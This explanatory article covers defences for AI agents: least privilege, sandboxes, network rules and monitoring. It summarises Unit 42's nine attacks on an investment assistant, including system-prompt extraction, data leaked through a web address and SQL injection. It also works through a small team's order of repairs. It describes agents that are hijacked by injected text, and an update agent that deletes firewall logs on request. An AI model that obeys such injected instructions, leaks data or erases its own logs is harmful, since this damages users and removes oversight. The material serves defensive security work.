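Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. It limits what an attacker gains from any of the three kinds of attack, unless the exploited program has wider permissions of its own. Least privilege often fails gradually. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts, whose permissions nobody reviews after the first day. An attacker who takes over one minor tool can change contracts and approve payments.

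The Frontier Model Forum describes a simple way to restrict access, based on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is most likely to leak private data if it can read that data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these conditions prevents many leaks. For instance, the mail assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, or send mail only to approved addresses. This does little against sabotage, though, because a hijacked assistant can delete the inbox without contacting anyone.

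A sandbox can limit the damage from a model-independent flaw in a program inside it, and from code that a hijacked model runs. It fails if it has a bug or if somebody has given it access to valuable files. It doesn't restrict tools that run outside it, such as one that sends mail through a company server.

Network rules can block every connection not on an approved list, which makes stolen data harder to send out. Some developers also stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. If an attacker puts a user's private messages into a web address, that address won't be in an index, so the agent won't open it. An attacker may still get the data out another way, such as through a public comment.

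Once an attack has begun, logs and monitoring can shorten it and help investigators, but the purchasing agent's fraudulent payments would appear in the logs as actions by a trusted account. Agents should also be unable to edit their own logs. In another Australian Signals Directorate scenario, an employee asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

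| Measure | Model-independent flaw | Model-dependent attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or correct check | Stops it | No effect | Stops it |
| Input validation | Stops some | Little effect | Stops some |
| Training and injection filters | No effect | Makes success rarer | Makes success rarer |
| Vetted tools | Keeps out some faulty tools | Keeps out some malicious tools | Both |
| Human approval | No effect if the attack bypasses the prompt | Stops some | Stops some |
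| Least privilege | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage |
| Sandbox and network rules | Limit damage | Limit damage | Limit damage |
| Logs and monitoring | Shorten the attack | Shorten the attack | Shorten the attack |

The Forum barely mentions patches and correct checks, the only measures that reliably stop an attack before it does anything. Its list is better suited to attacks that no patch can prevent and to flaws that nobody has found yet.

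### One application, two frameworks and the same nine attacks

Patching also has limits. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same investment assistant in CrewAI and AutoGen, two open-source agent frameworks. Both versions had the same instructions, models and tools. One agent took the user's requests and passed work to two others, one that read financial news and one that managed the user's shares.

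The researchers ran nine attacks against both versions. Three made the assistant reveal its agents, their instructions and the descriptions of their tools. In a fourth, a web page got the assistant to put a summary of the user's conversation into a web address on the attacker's site. The rule against opening unindexed addresses should block this fourth attack.

The other five used weaknesses around the model. The assistant's web reader could open pages on the company's private network. Its code tool could read passwords left in a shared folder and fetch a token for the company's cloud account. One database tool was open to SQL injection. Another returned any transaction when given its number, without checking whose it was.

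The first four attacks are model-dependent, and the last five are mixed if careless configuration counts as a harness flaw. The transaction attack needs almost no persuasion. The user asks for a transaction and the model looks it up, so a filter has nothing suspicious to detect. The only defence Unit 42 lists for it is scanning the tools for vulnerabilities, which might show a developer that the ownership check is missing.

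Unit 42 traced most of the weaknesses to insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools, and stressed that neither framework was vulnerable. A team that promptly installed every CrewAI update would still have had all five harness weaknesses, because they were in the team's own tools and settings. Fixing the harness therefore has to include reviewing the code and configuration the team added.

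The experiment is weaker evidence about the frameworks, because the two versions shared their tools, so a faulty tool was bound to cause trouble in both, and the researchers were not looking for framework bugs. LangGraph's storage flaws show that frameworks can have serious bugs too. Unit 42 also published no success rates, and its parent company sells a product that filters such attacks.

A newer comparison, Trajectory Labs' 2026 test of Claude Code and Codex, found large differences between products in the same scenarios. But the products used different models as well as different harnesses, so the test can't show how much the harness mattered.

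### A small team with four repairs to make

Suppose a team of five runs a coding agent that can write to its main repository and reads issues posted by the public. The team has four problems to deal with:

- A tool server is open to the internet and lets anyone run commands on the team's machine. A patch is available.
- The agent's token can change all of the team's repositories, although the agent needs only one.
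- A tester hid instructions in an issue, and in 2 of 100 attempts the agent added the tester's code to the main repository.
- The agent's sandbox has a flaw that gives full control of the machine to anyone who can already run programs on it.

The team wants to minimise the expected damage while it works through the list. Suppose repair 1 removes *w*₁ of expected damage per day and takes *t*₁ hours, and repair 2 removes *w*₂ and takes *t*₂. Doing repair 1 first leaves the second problem open for *t*₁ hours longer, which adds expected damage proportional to *w*₂ × *t*₁. The opposite order adds expected damage proportional to *w*₁ × *t*₂. Repair 1 should therefore go first if *w*₁ / *t*₁ is larger than *w*₂ / *t*₂, that is, if it removes more risk per hour of work.

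The figures below are invented, with damage on a scale where 100 is the loss of the whole machine.

| Repair | Chance of an attempt per day | Reliability | Damage avoided | Hours of work | Risk removed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the tool server | 5% | 100% | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| Narrow the token | 10% | 2% | 75 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Limit the injection | 10% | 2% | 20 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Fix the sandbox | 0.02% | 100% | 100 | 4 | 0.005 |

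The tool server is by far the first thing to fix, because strangers can reach it, the attack always works, the damage is severe and the repair is quick. The team should block outside connections within minutes and then install the patch. It should also check for intruders and replace any keys stored on the machine, because a patch doesn't remove someone who is already inside.

A small team can't count on going unnoticed. In an alert of 30 November, CISA said AI tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but don't change which vulnerabilities attackers target (reported in Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

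The token comes second. Its permissions determine how much damage a hijacked agent can do. The NSA describes a similar problem with a tool server for GitHub, where blanket access let malicious tools read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones. Replacing the token takes a few hours because the team must find which automated jobs depend on it. Replacing it also reduces the harm from injections that nobody has tested.

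The injection comes third. It succeeded in two of 100 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate of about 0.2 to 7 per cent. Only the model's developer can train the model to resist better, but the team can require a person to approve every change before it enters the main repository. The repository's host should enforce this rule so that a hijacked agent can't skip it. Because a reviewer may miss well-disguised code, the table lists this repair as avoiding only 20 of the 25 units of damage left after the token is fixed.

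The sandbox flaw comes last, at the next regular update. It can be exploited as reliably as the tool server's flaw and is as damaging, but an attacker first needs a way to run programs on the team's machine.

### What would change the order

The team should first find out whether "local access" includes the agent. If commands that the agent runs inside the sandbox can trigger the flaw, a stranger needs only a working injection, not an account on the machine, and the sandbox flaw becomes the second half of a mixed attack. With the same invented figures, fixing it would then remove about 0.055 units of risk per hour instead of 0.005, roughly the same as for the token.

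The tool server's place in the ranking depends on who can reach it. If only the team's own network can connect, and the daily chance of an attempt falls to 0.02 per cent, patching it removes 0.02 units per hour and ranks below the token. The attack would still work every time. The team might install the patch first anyway, since it takes only an hour.

If an attacker refined the injected text until it worked half the time, the figures for the token and the injection would rise 25-fold, to 1.25 and 0.5. The tool server would still come first at 5, but it would be much harder to justify leaving the other two until next month.

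Evidence of real attacks could matter more than any of these estimates. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that more than 40,000 vulnerabilities received CVE numbers in 2025, while CISA added about 400 to its list of exploited flaws. Some of the 400 were probably older, and CISA doesn't learn of every attack, but the figures give some idea of how selective attackers are. If the tool server's flaw is on CISA's list, or the server's logs show commands nobody on the team sent, the team should stop its other work and treat the machine as compromised.
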